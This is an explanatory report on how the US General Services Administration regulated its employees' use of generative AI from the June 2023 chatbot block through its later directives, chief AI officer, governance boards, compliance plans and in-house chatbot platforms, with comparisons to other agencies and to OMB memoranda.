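# How the US General Services Administration governs its own use of AI

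## The June 2023 block on public chatbots

The General Services Administration (GSA) provides buildings, purchasing and shared technology to the rest of the US federal government. Since 2023 it has had rules on how its own employees may use generative AI for work such as writing emails, awarding contracts and maintaining software. The first was a three-page instructional letter, IL-23-01, which David Shive, the agency's chief information officer, signed on 9 June 2023. It blocked staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools by default but let them apply for access. A standing directive on AI replaced the letter in June 2024, according to GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*.

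The chief information officer runs GSA IT, the office behind the agency's own computers and networks. According to Shive's official biography, GSA's *Chief Information Officer*, the post covers both the operations and the budget of that office. Under a later order on IT management (GSA, 2025), the officer writes IT policy and reviews and approves every IT contract, agreement and budget request. GSA's list of the office's divisions shows that the security staff who would have to put a block in place also belong to GSA IT. So Shive could both write the rule and direct the staff who would enforce it.

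A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to generate text in reply to a prompt, which is whatever the user types or pastes in. A public chatbot runs on the vendor's servers, so every prompt is sent to the vendor. Most of IL-23-01 is about what users may send.

GSA issues its internal rules as directives, which GSA's *Directives Library* defines as policies or guidelines that an agency issues for its employees to follow. Directives include both orders and instructional letters. An order covers a subject on a standing basis and keeps its number through successive revisions (2185.1A, 2185.1B and so on). An instructional letter usually responds to a particular change. GSA's *Federal Acquisition Service Instructional Letter 2012* describes the letters of that service, GSA's purchasing arm, as generally requiring staff to act because a regulation or program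 has changed. A letter can last as long as many orders do, and GSA's list of active directives includes a 2024 letter on digital services that runs for three years. IL-23-01 had a term of little more than one year. Cooper (2023), reporting on it three days after Shive signed, gave its end date as 30 June 2024, which fits Shive's description of the policy as interim.

### What the letter required

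By default, the policy barred all employees and contractors from accessing "publicly available, third party Generative AI LLM endpoints and tools" from the GSA network or government-furnished equipment. An endpoint is a network address to which a program sends requests for a model to answer, so the block covered software that calls a model as well as people using a chatbot in a browser. It also covered GSA laptops used at home. The policy applied to the Office of Inspector General and the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which are legally independent, only as far as that independence allowed.

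In the letter, GSA defined generative AI as a system that uses LLMs to generate natural-language text. This is narrower than the usual meaning: the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, also includes images, audio and video. Under the letter's wording, the block probably did not cover tools that only generate images.

Shive allowed exceptions for research relevant to the requester's role, position or organization, and for non-sensitive uses in which the input was already in the public domain or the question was general. In both cases, the employee filled in a form describing the intended use and acknowledged GSA's general rules of behavior for IT, which forbid exposing internal federal data. Shive left the chief information security officer's staff to decide how to review these requests, for individuals or for whole groups. The letter contains no grounds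 for refusal, no deadline for an answer and no expiry date for approvals.

Shive prohibited employees from using personal devices for government work, except those that meet GSA's bring-your-own-device rules. This largely ruled out using a phone to get around the block on GSA laptops. As written, however, the block did not cover an approved personal phone on a mobile connection, which is neither GSA equipment nor on the GSA network. The only protection in that case was the rule on what employees could type into a chatbot.

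The letter's broadest rule barred everyone, even those with an approved exception, from entering federal nonpublic information into an LLM prompt. Shive's examples included financial disclosures, protected acquisition material (such as bids under evaluation), personally identifiable information, business information that identifies a company, and controlled unclassified information, the government's label for material that is sensitive but not secret. The definition also covered ordinary work products, emails and conversations meant to stay inside GSA or to precede a decision, which make up most of the text that most office workers handle in a day.

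The letter had separate provisions for models not run by an outside service. Anyone running a small downloadable model on a GSA computer had to follow the agency's existing order on IT standards. Shive named Alpaca and Open-LLaMA, both new that spring, as examples. A model that GSA deployed and managed needed an authorization to operate, the formal security approval for a federal information system. It needed further, specific authorization to handle personal information, to have privileged access to GSA systems, or to send data to systems without GSA's approval. Deploying its own model was the clearest way for GSA to use an LLM with internal documents, and the agency later built its own chatbot, citing the security and privacy shortcomings of outside tools as a reason.

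Shive allowed staff to use only software code that was already public and told them not to put code from GSA's private repositories into publicly available LLMs. He also allowed for tools whose owner had an explicit policy on training.

Approved users also had to check by hand any output that was code or publishable material. They had to check that it was accurate, worked and suited its purpose. They also had to check for intellectual property problems, since vendors might have trained their models on text they did not have full rights to use. The letter did not require these checks for internal notes, such as a chatbot's summary used for background reading. Staff could not use LLMs to generate malicious, inappropriate or illegal material. GSA gave notice that it monitored internet traffic, including traffic to public LLMs.

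### The two leaks

GSA justifies the block in two sentences of the letter, each describing a different risk. One is that federal data could end up on a platform not authorized to hold it. The other is that the vendor could train its model on what users typed, which could later appear in the model's responses to someone else. The letter cites no instance of either.

A vendor's terms matter much more for leaks through model training than for leaks through storage. If a contracting officer pastes a draft bid evaluation into a public chatbot, the storage leak happens as soon as the text reaches a server that GSA has never assessed. A vendor's promise to delete the text after a month shortens the exposure but doesn't prevent it. Only an authorization for the service itself would do that.

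For text to leak through training, several more things have to go wrong. The vendor has to keep the text and train on it, the model has to retain enough of it to reproduce, and someone has to enter a prompt that brings it out. Terms that rule out training stop this early if the vendor keeps to them, but a customer has little means of checking.

Nine months after signing the letter, Shive gave a more concrete reason for it. FedScoop's *With generative AI, GSA encouraged its workforce to ‘explore this space’* (2024) reports a talk in which he said GSA at first let staff experiment and watched what they did. It could watch closely because its network runs on "zero trust", a security design that checks every user, device and request, even those already inside the network. Some staff tried beta sites, some were "writing term papers", and some connected the tools to public data, which was fine.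 Others tried to connect them to private internal datasets, "and we needed to cut everything off".

This is better evidence for the block than anything in the letter, though it is a chief information officer's recollection of his own decision, without dates or numbers. Shive spoke of people trying to make such connections but did not say whether any data got out. He also said that the request process had ended the behavior, which may well be true, but the network block, the privacy reminders and people's awareness that they were being watched all began at about the same time, and any of them could have ended it.

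### Three requests

For example, an employee who wants ChatGPT to summarize a published report must file the form because the block applies. The request clearly fits the second exception, since the report is already in the public domain and the use is not sensitive. Once the security staff approve the request, the employee may paste in the report. If the summary is for publication, the employee must check it by hand first.

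A GSA spokesperson later told FedScoop, for its survey of agency policies *How risky is ChatGPT?*, that LLM responses "may not be used in production workflows". IL-23-01 does not contain that limit, so staff who had only the letter would not have known about it. The limit might rule out a routine in which staff summarized every incoming report with an LLM and used the results in their regular work.

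The employee cannot use the chatbot to redraft an internal email, even with the form, because the letter lists emails among the nonpublic information that must stay out of prompts. Deleting the names may not help, since the ban covers internal work products and conversations as well as personal details. The employee could get approval to ask a general question, such as how to decline a meeting politely, and then rewrite the email alone. A model could work on the text itself only if GSA ran it and had authorized it for that purpose.

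The letter is hardest to apply to debugging code from a private GSA repository. Using a public chatbot for this is plainly forbidden. However, the letter bars code-generating LLMs from accessing nonpublic GSA code "unless there is an explicit policy from the LLM's owner" that the code will never be "retained for nor used to train LLMs". A coding assistant sold to businesses on such terms would seem to qualify for this exception.

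That reading has two problems. Private code is surely a nonpublic work product, and the general ban on nonpublic information has no exception for vendors with good terms. A lawyer might answer that the specific clause on code overrides the general one, but the letter does not settle this. The condition also addresses only the risk that code leaks through training. A vendor could meet it and still hold GSA's code on a server without GSA's authorization. A cautious employee would have asked first, or given the chatbot a general question about the error message that included no private code.

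### Other agencies in 2023

GSA was early to restrict public chatbots, but not the first. In April 2023, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) sent staff a memo that neither banned nor approved the tools but discouraged entering private data, according to FedScoop. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) blocked ChatGPT and similar sites in early May. It was worried about "data breaches, identity theft, financial fraud" and the release of privileged information, Federal News Network reported. EPA staff with a "compelling" use could ask an information security officer for an exception. GSA allowed broader exceptions and told staff in advance what kinds of requests it might approve.

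A few weeks after EPA acted, the Administration for Children and Families, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, took the opposite approach and let staff use chatbots. Its acting chief information officer, Kevin Duvall, issued guidance with six considerations for users. Staff were to keep personal and health information out of the tools and not rely on them for decisions. Duvall wrote that the office was "balancing risk, while still exploring this technology".

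These agencies largely agreed that the data should stay out of prompts, but they differed on whether to trust employees to keep it out. Guidance takes little effort and lets people learn, but it fails whenever someone is careless or in a hurry, and what Shive saw in GSA's experimental phase suggests that some people were. A block prevents careless use, but it also stops many harmless uses.

More agencies blocked public chatbots as the year went on. The Agriculture Department, which had rated ChatGPT's risk as "high", prohibited official use in October 2023. FedScoop's *More federal agencies join in temporarily blocking or banning ChatGPT* reports that the Energy Department, Veterans Affairs and the Social Security Administration had also blocked access by early 2024, though Energy made exceptions for business needs. Homeland Security instead conditionally approved several public tools, but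 only for trained staff using public information. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, discouraged outright bans and encouraged agencies to limit access where necessary and write guidelines for particular uses. GSA's letter, which blocked access but allowed exceptions, already somewhat resembled this approach.

### Publication, and how many exceptions

Accounts differ on whether GSA made the letter public. Federal News Network obtained a copy and reported that GSA had chosen not to release it. A GSA spokesperson emailed a short description, saying that the policy gave "initial guidelines for what's appropriate and what's not". FedScoop later described it as a policy GSA had publicly released in June 2023. Both accounts can be true if GSA declined at first and posted the text later that month. The full text did eventually appear on GSA's website. Cooper had the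 expiry date by 12 June, so the contents had reached someone outside GSA within three days.

How many people got access despite the block is unknown. Shive described the request process in a March 2024 talk but gave no figures. In June 2024 Zach Whitman, by then GSA's chief AI officer, said the agency had been helping people get familiar with tools "like ChatGPT and Google Gemini" (GSA, 2024), which suggests that some staff had access. In GSA (2025), the agency described itself as one of the first with a policy on public LLM tools, but it gave no number of requests, approvals or refusals.

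The closest figure comes from a later pilot. *Learning about employees’ experience and support needs while using AI* reports that about 250 employees received Google's Gemini in a secure test environment from October 2024. GSA IT set up that pilot after IL-23-01 was no longer in effect, so the figure does not show who had applied under the old form. In practice, IL-23-01 was a registration scheme with a data rule if the security staff approved nearly every request, but close to a ban if they approved only a handful.

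## The chief AI officer, the 2024 directive and the first compliance plan

In his October 2023 executive order on AI (Executive Order 14110), President Biden told federal agencies to each name a chief AI officer (CAIO) to coordinate their use of AI, promote it and manage its risks. He left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies. OMB published a draft memorandum on 1 November, and its director, Shalanda Young, issued the final version, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024.

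*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) gave agencies 60 days to name their chief AI officers. The 24 large agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, including GSA, also had 60 days to convene an AI governance board of senior officials, which had to meet at least twice a year. Smaller agencies did not need a board. Every agency had 180 days to publish either a compliance plan or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. Agencies also had to publish an inventory of their AI uses each year, with exceptions for defense and intelligence. They had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum safeguards to their riskiest uses or stop those uses.

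The safeguards covered two kinds of AI use. A use is rights-impacting if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organization that significantly affects their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. It is safety-impacting if the output could significantly affect, among other things, human life or the environment. GSA was already using AI to route IT service tickets to the right team. The safeguards would not apply to that use, because a misrouted ticket wastes someone's time but doesn't deprive anyone of a job or a benefit. If GSA chose which job applicants to interview mainly by an AI score, that use would be rights-impacting.

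Before using AI of either kind, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and have someone who had not helped develop it review the results. Once the system was running, the agency had to watch for declining performance, review the risks at least once a year and train the operators. For rights-impacting uses, the agency also had to check for discrimination, consult the people affected and notify anyone who received an adverse decision. Where practicable, it had to offer these people an appeal and a way to opt out in favor of a human.

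Young's directive addressed the risks of relying on an AI system's output. Its definition of those risks expressly excluded the privacy and security of the data users put in, which existing policies still covered. IL-23-01 dealt mostly with that data, so GSA could not comply just by extending the letter. It needed a way to judge each use of AI by its consequences.

### Whitman's appointment and powers

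GSA named its CAIO before OMB had finished the memorandum. On 29 November 2023, GSA announced that Zach Whitman would take the role, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Whitman had been GSA's chief data scientist since July, after more than seven years as chief data officer at the Census Bureau. Young later told agencies that had appointed a CAIO early to check whether that official needed more authority.

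Only the CAIO can waive a minimum safeguard for a particular system. OMB also lists purposes that it presumes to be rights-impacting or safety-impacting, and only the CAIO can determine, after a documented risk assessment, that a particular system with a listed purpose is neither. Young barred CAIOs from delegating either decision, and agencies had to report both kinds to OMB.

On most other matters, the CAIO advises or coordinates. The CAIO advises the chief financial officer on the cost of AI work, and helps officials weigh the risks of AI when they decide whether to grant authorizations to operate. Other officials kept their existing powers, so Shive's office still controlled GSA's networks and IT purchases.

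Young also made CAIOs responsible for advocating AI within their agencies and for controlling its risks. Whitman's public statements in 2024 were mostly advocacy. In a GSA blog post a week after the new directive, he compared AI to email and the internet, which GSA had adopted early. "We didn't know exactly how those tools were going to help us," he said. He wanted AI to take over repetitive work so that staff could spend more time with customers and on strategy, and he named knowledge retrieval, predictive analytics and software development as promising areas. He also said GSA was working to ensure that technology was used appropriately and supported equity and accessibility, but he gave no example of a use he would turn down.

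### Should the CAIO have another job?

Agencies could give the CAIO role to someone who already held another post, as long as that person had significant expertise in AI. For *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) searched for the CAIOs of 266 agencies and found that 80 agencies had publicly named theirs by 20 October 2024. Of those 80 officials, 71 held another post, and at least 23 were chief information officers. The study came from Stanford University, including its Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), and the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work.

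Some of the CAIOs the researchers interviewed defended the arrangement as practical. Deadlines were short and money was tight, and an insider already knows the agency's systems, data and people. A small agency may not have enough AI work to fill a full-time job. One CAIO said organizations may also resist creating another top-level post.

CAIOs at larger agencies saw more value in a dedicated officer, because the AI work there is complex and the CAIO also has to answer questions from Congress, oversight bodies and the press. Expertise was another concern. Only the Justice Department had appointed someone from outside government, a computer science professor, and one interviewee thought the council of CAIOs knew too little about AI. Many CAIOs also appear to have had little help. Outside the Defense Department, agencies that requested money for their CAIO's office asked for an average of $270,000.

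The case for a full-time CAIO at a large agency seems plausible, but it rests on only a handful of anonymous interviews. Wang and colleagues did not test whether agencies with full-time CAIOs managed AI better, and with only nine such officers in the sample, they would have had little to compare.

GSA appears to have combined two posts as well, since MeriTalk reported Whitman's new role without suggesting he was leaving the old one. The two jobs have more in common than most such pairs, and a chief data scientist is more likely than most officials to understand how models fail. GSA also avoided having Shive, its chief information officer, lead the review of AI systems that his own office ran. But a chief data scientist may also build models, and could end up reviewing his own.

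### Directive 2185.1A

Directive 2185.1A replaced IL-23-01 on 7 June 2024 and covered AI in general rather than only LLMs. It set rules for how GSA assesses, buys, uses and monitors AI on its network. GSA replaced it with a second version, 2185.1B, in November 2025.

The directive let employees use public AI tools for non-sensitive purposes, including professional development and training, according to GSA's September 2024 compliance plan. IL-23-01 had already allowed non-sensitive uses for staff who got approval, which limited how much the directive changed. The new permission was for individual use, with "the specific goal of gaining familiarity with market offerings". The plan does not mention whether employees still had to file a request first.

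For example, an employee could try using ChatGPT to summarize a published report, but a team that relied on such summaries for its regular work would presumably have had to submit the practice for review. GSA put its detailed guidance on generative AI on an internal website, so the public could not see exactly when review was required.

### The board and the Safety Team

GSA set up two bodies to review AI uses. The AI Governance Board set policy and decided the riskiest cases. GSA's deputy administrator chaired it, with Whitman as co-chair. The AI Safety Team, which Whitman chaired, reviewed proposals in detail. Its members came from the same offices as the board's.

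An archived copy of the plan, which GSA last updated on 24 September 2024, lists 19 other board members, including the chief information officer, the chief privacy officer, the general counsel and the head of civil rights. A later copy of the page, still headed "September 2024", lists only 18. It omits the chief diversity and inclusion officer, with no note of the change. M-24-10 had required boards to include officials responsible for equity. It also suggested including the inspector general's office, which appears in neither list.

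### How GSA reviewed a proposed use

Suppose a GSA office wants to use software that scores job applications to help choose whom to interview. The office submits the proposal to the Safety Team, which handles intake, and Whitman assigns a team member as the proposal's steward. The steward has to summarize the proposal in their own words and present it to the rest of the team. This should be a useful check, because a steward who can't explain what the software does will probably notice while writing the summary.

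The team consults the people concerned and assesses the risks. The obvious risks here are bias and the privacy of applicants' data. The team also checks that the software is technically feasible, fits with GSA's existing systems and complies with the law. GSA's *Artificial intelligence guidance and resources* says the team was to develop a risk rubric to make these judgments more consistent.

The team then has to classify the use. GSA's *Managing risks from the use of AI* (2025), an archived copy of part of the plan, confirms that GSA adopted OMB's two definitions and added no criteria of its own. For the scoring software, the main question is whether the score is a principal basis for choosing whom to interview. It clearly is if recruiters open only the 20 highest-scoring applications. If they read every application and look at the score afterwards, the office could argue that it isn't.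 The answer depends heavily on how the office describes its hiring process and on whether recruiters keep to that description when they are busy. To avoid the safeguards for a purpose on OMB's list of presumed cases, the office also needs Whitman's written determination.

If the use is neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting, the Safety Team approves or rejects it and records its reasons. Otherwise, the team sends a recommendation to the board, which makes the final decision. The board probably reviews only rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses, because one passage of the plan assigns it only those, and it would be impractical for some 20 senior officials to review every routine system, such as a ticket router. In another passage, however, GSA describes the board's review as confirming that "all AI systems" meet the agency's standards before deployment.

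The board's review adds seniority but little independence. Whitman led the team that made the recommendation and co-chaired the board that received it, and the same offices were represented on both. M-24-10 required only that the independent reviewer had not been directly involved in developing the system. GSA's plan has no rule on whether members should step aside when their own office has proposed the use.

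Even with the board's approval, the office would have to carry out the minimum safeguards and keep records of its risk assessments, real-world tests and data audits.

### Waivers

A waiver lets an agency use a rights-impacting or safety-impacting system without one or more of the minimum safeguards. Young allowed waivers if meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical agency operations. The CAIO must make this finding in writing, based on a risk assessment of the specific system and how the agency uses it.

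M-24-10 let the CAIO grant a waiver after coordinating with other officials. At GSA, whoever wants a waiver must also submit a formal request to the board, and both the board and the CAIO must approve it. GSA then reports the waiver to OMB within 30 days, tracks it and reviews it routinely, and the CAIO can revoke it if new risks emerge. From December 2024, agencies also had to recertify their waivers every year and publish a summary of each, with its justification, as far as the law allowed.

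GSA had issued no waivers when it published the plan, but this is weak evidence of strictness because the safeguards did not become mandatory until 1 December. An agency that expected to miss the deadline could also ask OMB for an extension of up to a year.

### Stopping a system, and the controls GSA still lacked

If GSA found that a system already in use broke the rules, the board and the chief information officer's office would issue a termination order. GSA would then revoke access to the system, shut it down, and secure, keep or destroy its data as required. An incident response team would coordinate the shutdown and then review what went wrong. GSA would also announce the termination and the reasons for it, though the plan does not specify whether the announcement would be public.

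The plan sets no deadline for a termination order and names no one who could suspend a system while the board considers the case. This could matter because M-24-10 required only two full board meetings a year. In practice, GSA IT could probably act sooner, as it did with public chatbots in 2023.

The plan mixes controls that GSA already had with others that it only intended to introduce:

| Area | In place by September 2024 | Planned |
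|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Tracking of AI interactions at the network level; automated alerts for breaches of compliance standards | A strategy for monitoring how AI systems behave and perform |
| Generative AI | Internal guidance; review of proposed uses | Continuous monitoring, for which GSA was still evaluating tools |
| Records | A duty to document assessments and tests | A central repository for the documents |
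| Audits | A Safety Team with responsibility for internal audits | Periodic audits and performance reviews of AI systems |
| Risk limits | OMB's definitions | Risk tolerance thresholds, for the board to set |

The gap in monitoring is the most important. Network monitoring can detect that an employee connected to a chatbot or that a system sent data somewhere it shouldn't have, but it cannot easily detect that software for scoring job applications has started to rank older applicants lower. Someone has to examine the scores to find that. GSA already had automated alerts, but if the agency was still working out how to monitor its systems' behavior, those alerts probably could not catch this kind of failure.

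M-24-10 required agencies to monitor rights-impacting and safety-impacting systems for declining performance and changes in their effects on people. GSA published its plan less than ten weeks before that requirement took effect. The agency could still have met the deadline by having staff check the few affected systems by hand.

### How GSA's plan compared with others

All 24 large agencies published compliance plans, but five, including the Justice and Commerce departments, missed the 24 September deadline. GSA met it. Wang and colleagues scored 42 agencies' plans on 58 points, most of them questions about whether the agency had described or set up a given process. GSA's plan ranked first for overall responsiveness. The plans from Veterans Affairs, Homeland Security and Agriculture were also extensive, while the Office of Government Ethics and some others wrote much less.

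This ranking reflects how thoroughly GSA answered OMB's questions, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not assess whether its controls worked. For example, one of the 58 points was for describing how the agency would terminate a non-compliant system, which GSA could earn without ever having tried the procedure. GSA's plan reproduces many of OMB's questions and answers them in order, which probably helped its score. In their interviews, Wang and colleagues saw a risk of "compliance theater", in which agencies follow the rules formally but show little real leadership on AI.

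Most of the other plans were vague about generative AI. Of the 42 agencies, 25 had written internal guidance on it, but only nine explained how they put their safeguards into practice. Those that gave details made different choices. The Social Security Administration kept its block on outside services, while the State Department required a person to review every generative AI output, including those for internal use.

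## How the rules changed in 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy and gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10. Russell Vought, OMB's new director, issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April. GSA had written its 2024 compliance plan in response to M-24-10, so it needed a new one.

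### One risk category instead of two

Vought kept most of the structure Young had set up. Agencies still needed a CAIO and an inventory, and the large ones still needed a governance board. But his memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, made adoption the priority. Agencies were to remove obstacles to using AI and prefer American products, and the 24 large agencies had 180 days to publish a strategy for using more AI.

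The high-impact AI category replaced the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Software that scores job applications would still qualify if recruiters relied mainly on the score. An office that wanted to avoid the safeguards could still argue that its recruiters didn't rely mainly on it.

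For high-impact uses, Vought kept the impact assessment, testing before deployment, independent review, monitoring and operator training. He also kept human oversight, a way to appeal where appropriate, and consultation with users and the public. He dropped the separate duties to look for and reduce discrimination, to notify people who receive an adverse decision, and to offer an opt-out where practicable. Small, short pilots certified by the CAIO can go ahead without the full safeguards.

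Agencies must still consider civil rights in the impact assessment, and discrimination law applies whatever OMB requires. But OMB no longer explicitly tells agencies to look for disparities, so an office can more easily finish the paperwork without doing so.

### From blocking chatbots to supplying one

GSA was moving away from its 2023 block before the change of president. On 10 January 2025, it announced that it was expanding its employee pilot of LLM tools. Within two months, it had deployed its own chatbot, GSAi. *DOGE Has Deployed Its GSAi Custom Chatbot for 1,500 Federal Workers*, published by Wired in March 2025, describes GSAi as a tool for drafting emails, summarizing text and writing code, with a choice of models from Anthropic and Meta.

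Wired credited the speed of the release to officials linked to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, but also reported that the work had been under way for months. In *Dr. Zach Whitman*, Reynolds credits Whitman with a key role in developing the tool. These accounts are compatible because Whitman's side of the agency had a project and the new leadership wanted it released quickly.

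The rule on what data staff could enter changed much less than the tool. According to Wired, an internal memo told staff not to enter personally identifiable information or federal nonpublic information, including work products and emails meant to stay inside GSA. The list in IL-23-01 is similar. The ban on pasting internal emails into ChatGPT in 2023 still applied to GSAi in March 2025, even though GSA ran the service itself.

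GSA seems to have relaxed the rule later that year. Whitman (2025), in *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, describes a chatbot available to every GSA employee and lists among its uses summarizing meeting notes, which are usually internal. Some limits remained, since he also writes that staff cannot use sensitive data without explicit clearance and a valid authorization to operate, but he doesn't say whether these limits cover ordinary internal documents.

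One employee told Wired that GSAi was about as good as an intern and gave generic answers. Wired also reported the rollout alongside the layoffs then under way at GSA, which made the tool look like a replacement for staff. Whitman's strategy describes a different purpose, "drudge reduction", in which AI takes over repetitive tasks so that employees can do more valuable work. Neither side had much evidence, since one user's opinion of an early version proves little and Whitman later told FedScoop that his team was still trying to quantify the value agencies got from chatbots.

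GSA then turned the internal tool into a service for other agencies. It launched USAi in August 2025 as a shared platform for trying out AI models, according to GSA's *AI in action* (2025). Engineers from its Technology Transformation Services and GSA IT, the office that had enforced the 2023 block, built the platform, and GSA is now one of its customers. USAi has a chatbot, an interface that lets agencies' own software call the models, and a console for comparing models' performance, safety and bias.

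GovCIO Media & Research's *GSA Positions Itself as a Federal AI ‘Enabler,’ CAIO Says* reports a talk in which Whitman said that the presidential transition had shifted priorities towards speed, and that GSA wanted its staff to have "best-in-class tools" regardless. Shive, who signed the 2023 block, was still chief information officer in August 2026. Graham (2026), in *GSA’s digital roadmap looks to enhance agencies’ services, CIO says*, reports that by then he was talking about faster adoption, which he said had "disrupted the longstanding practice of how technology is driven into this government".

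### The September 2025 strategy and compliance plan

GSA dated its strategy 30 September 2025, OMB's deadline, and published a new compliance plan the same month. Much of the plan, including the procedures for waivers and for shutting systems down, repeats the 2024 text with new names. The board and the treatment of risky uses are different.

The Evidence-Based Data Governance Executive (EDGE) Board took over the work of the AI Governance Board. It also sets, updates and funds GSA's data priorities and enforces the laws on data governance. There is a good case for combining data and AI oversight, since many AI failures start with poor data. But combining them also gives Whitman a lot of responsibility, because he is both chief data officer and chief AI officer.

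The GSA plan lists 20 board members besides the two leaders. They include the evaluation officer and the statistical official, whose posts Congress created in the 2018 law on evidence and data that the board enforces. The head of civil rights kept a seat. The list does not include a chief diversity and inclusion officer, whom GSA had already removed from the online version of the 2024 list, and it still includes no one from the inspector general's office.

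OMB asked agencies how they decide which uses are high-impact. GSA's answer does not explain this, and instead describes what happens after a use is classified as high-impact. Before deployment, the system's owner must complete an AI impact statement and submit a test plan. The plan has to show testing in realistic conditions and a way for people to contest results. The CAIO or a designee then evaluates the system independently. Once the system is running, the owner must monitor it, train its operators, have people regularly check its decisions and give the public a plain-language notice.

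GSA adds requirements for what it calls "higher-impact" AI. The owner must look for algorithmic bias before deployment, reduce any disparate impact on protected classes, test the system with users and ask for their comments. While the system is in use, the owner must keep checking it for discrimination, notify people it affects negatively and provide a fallback. People can also opt out where practicable.

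GSA kept, on paper, the main protections that Vought had dropped. They closely match M-24-10's extra safeguards for rights-impacting AI, so GSA probably carried them over from that memo. But the plan never defines "higher-impact", so an owner could accept that a system is high-impact but deny that the bias checks for "higher-impact" systems apply.

Login.gov, GSA's sign-in service for federal websites, shows how the two lists might work. It verifies people's identities by face matching, which Whitman's strategy classes as high-impact. The impact statement would cover privacy and the harm of wrongly turning someone away. A realistic test would use photos taken on ordinary phones in bad light, and contestability would mean that a person whose photo fails can challenge the result. The further list would also require GSA to check whether the software fails more often for some groups, and to offer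 another way to prove identity. Whitman writes that the additional testing is meant partly to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which suggests that GSA applies the further list here.

The independence of the evaluation depends on the independence of the CAIO. That is probably fine for a product that another office bought or built. The evaluation would be much less independent for a high-impact tool built on USAi, because Whitman, the CAIO, helped develop the chatbot that USAi grew out of. He could appoint a designee, but the plan has no rule on when he must.

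GSA had still issued no waivers. As in 2024, this is weak evidence that GSA was strict, because M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place.

GSA also made little visible progress on monitoring. In the 2025 plan, the strategy for monitoring AI systems' behavior, the tools for monitoring generative AI and the central repository are unfinished, as they were a year earlier. Whitman's strategy gives a more positive account, describing detailed usage and performance data from USAi and GSA's data platform that can reveal bias or a decline in performance. Both documents could be accurate if the new platforms had good monitoring and the rest of GSA's systems did not.

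### Two new versions of the directive

In the compliance plan, GSA promised to issue a new order, Directive 2185.2, *Accelerating Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence at GSA*, by 29 December 2025. Instead, it revised the existing order, kept the title *Use of Artificial Intelligence at GSA*, and signed the revision as version 2185.1B on 4 November (GSA, 2025).

Under 2185.1B, the AI Safety Team decides alone on requests to assess a product, use a pre-approved application or do research. A system that GSA uses or intends to use in its regular work also needs the CAIO's approval. High-impact uses go to the EDGE Board for a final decision.

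The software that routes IT tickets therefore needs approval from both the Safety Team and Whitman. The 2024 plan mentioned only the team's decision. Since Whitman chairs the team, the added approval may change little in practice, but it gives the CAIO a formal veto over routine systems. He can also exempt whole categories of AI from review by either body, and a long list of exemptions could matter more than anything else in the directive.

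The directive is less clear about stopping a system. It lets the board and the Safety Team recommend a shutdown, whereas under the compliance plan the board and the chief information officer's office issue the termination order together. Ordinary users must now report unregistered or high-impact AI uses if they believe the system's owner hasn't done so, which could help in practice.

Four months later, on 11 March 2026, GSA (2026) replaced this version with 2185.1C. Its statements of purpose, background and scope are nearly identical to those in 2185.1B, except that they cite another OMB memorandum, M-26-04. In its summary of changes, GSA mentions only alignment with executive orders and OMB memoranda.

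Vought had issued M-26-04 on 11 December 2025 to carry out Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for the LLMs that agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under ideological neutrality, the vendor should not build partisan or ideological judgments into the model's answers. Agencies have to put both principles into their contracts and get basic documentation on the model from the vendor. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the principles.

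OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and GSA signed 2185.1C that day. GSA very likely issued the new version to meet the deadline.

M-26-04 addresses a different kind of bias from the one GSA's compliance plan covers. A chatbot that slants its answers on a political question would violate the neutrality principle. The checks for "higher-impact" AI should find face-matching software that fails more often on darker skin, which would not violate that principle. A system could pass either test and fail the other, so M-26-04 does not make up for any weakness in the discrimination checks.

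### New names for the same bodies

GSA also edited its web pages without issuing a new plan. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025), the page that now combines the strategy and plan, was updated on 11 May 2026. By then the AI Safety Team had become the AI Oversight Committee.

| Role | September 2024 | September 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible official | Chief AI officer | Chief AI officer | Chief AI officer | Chief SI Officer |
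| Decision-making board | AI Governance Board | EDGE Board | EDGE Board | SI Governance Board |
| Working group | AI Safety Team | AI Safety Team | AI Oversight Committee | SI Oversight Committee |

The Oversight Committee has the same duties as the Safety Team, identically worded, and representatives from the same ten offices. The list of offices differs only in calling the Office of Small and Disadvantaged Business Utilization the "Office of Small Business". GSA gave no reason for the committee's new name. The motive may have been political, since the Commerce Department had dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute in June 2025, but "oversight" is also a fair description of what the group does.

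These edits left older errors in place. In May 2026 the page still listed Directive 2185.2 as due in December 2025. It also described 2185.1A as the order in force, though that order was two versions out of date, so an employee who relied on the page would have followed the wrong directive. The page also cited an OMB memorandum "M-25-210", which does not exist.

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of AI. According to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the order left the legal definition unchanged. GSA's *SI governance*, updated on 16 October, therefore lists a Chief SI Officer, an SI Governance Board and an SI Oversight Committee. The officer still measures performance and oversees the plans and inventory, and the board still makes the decisions.

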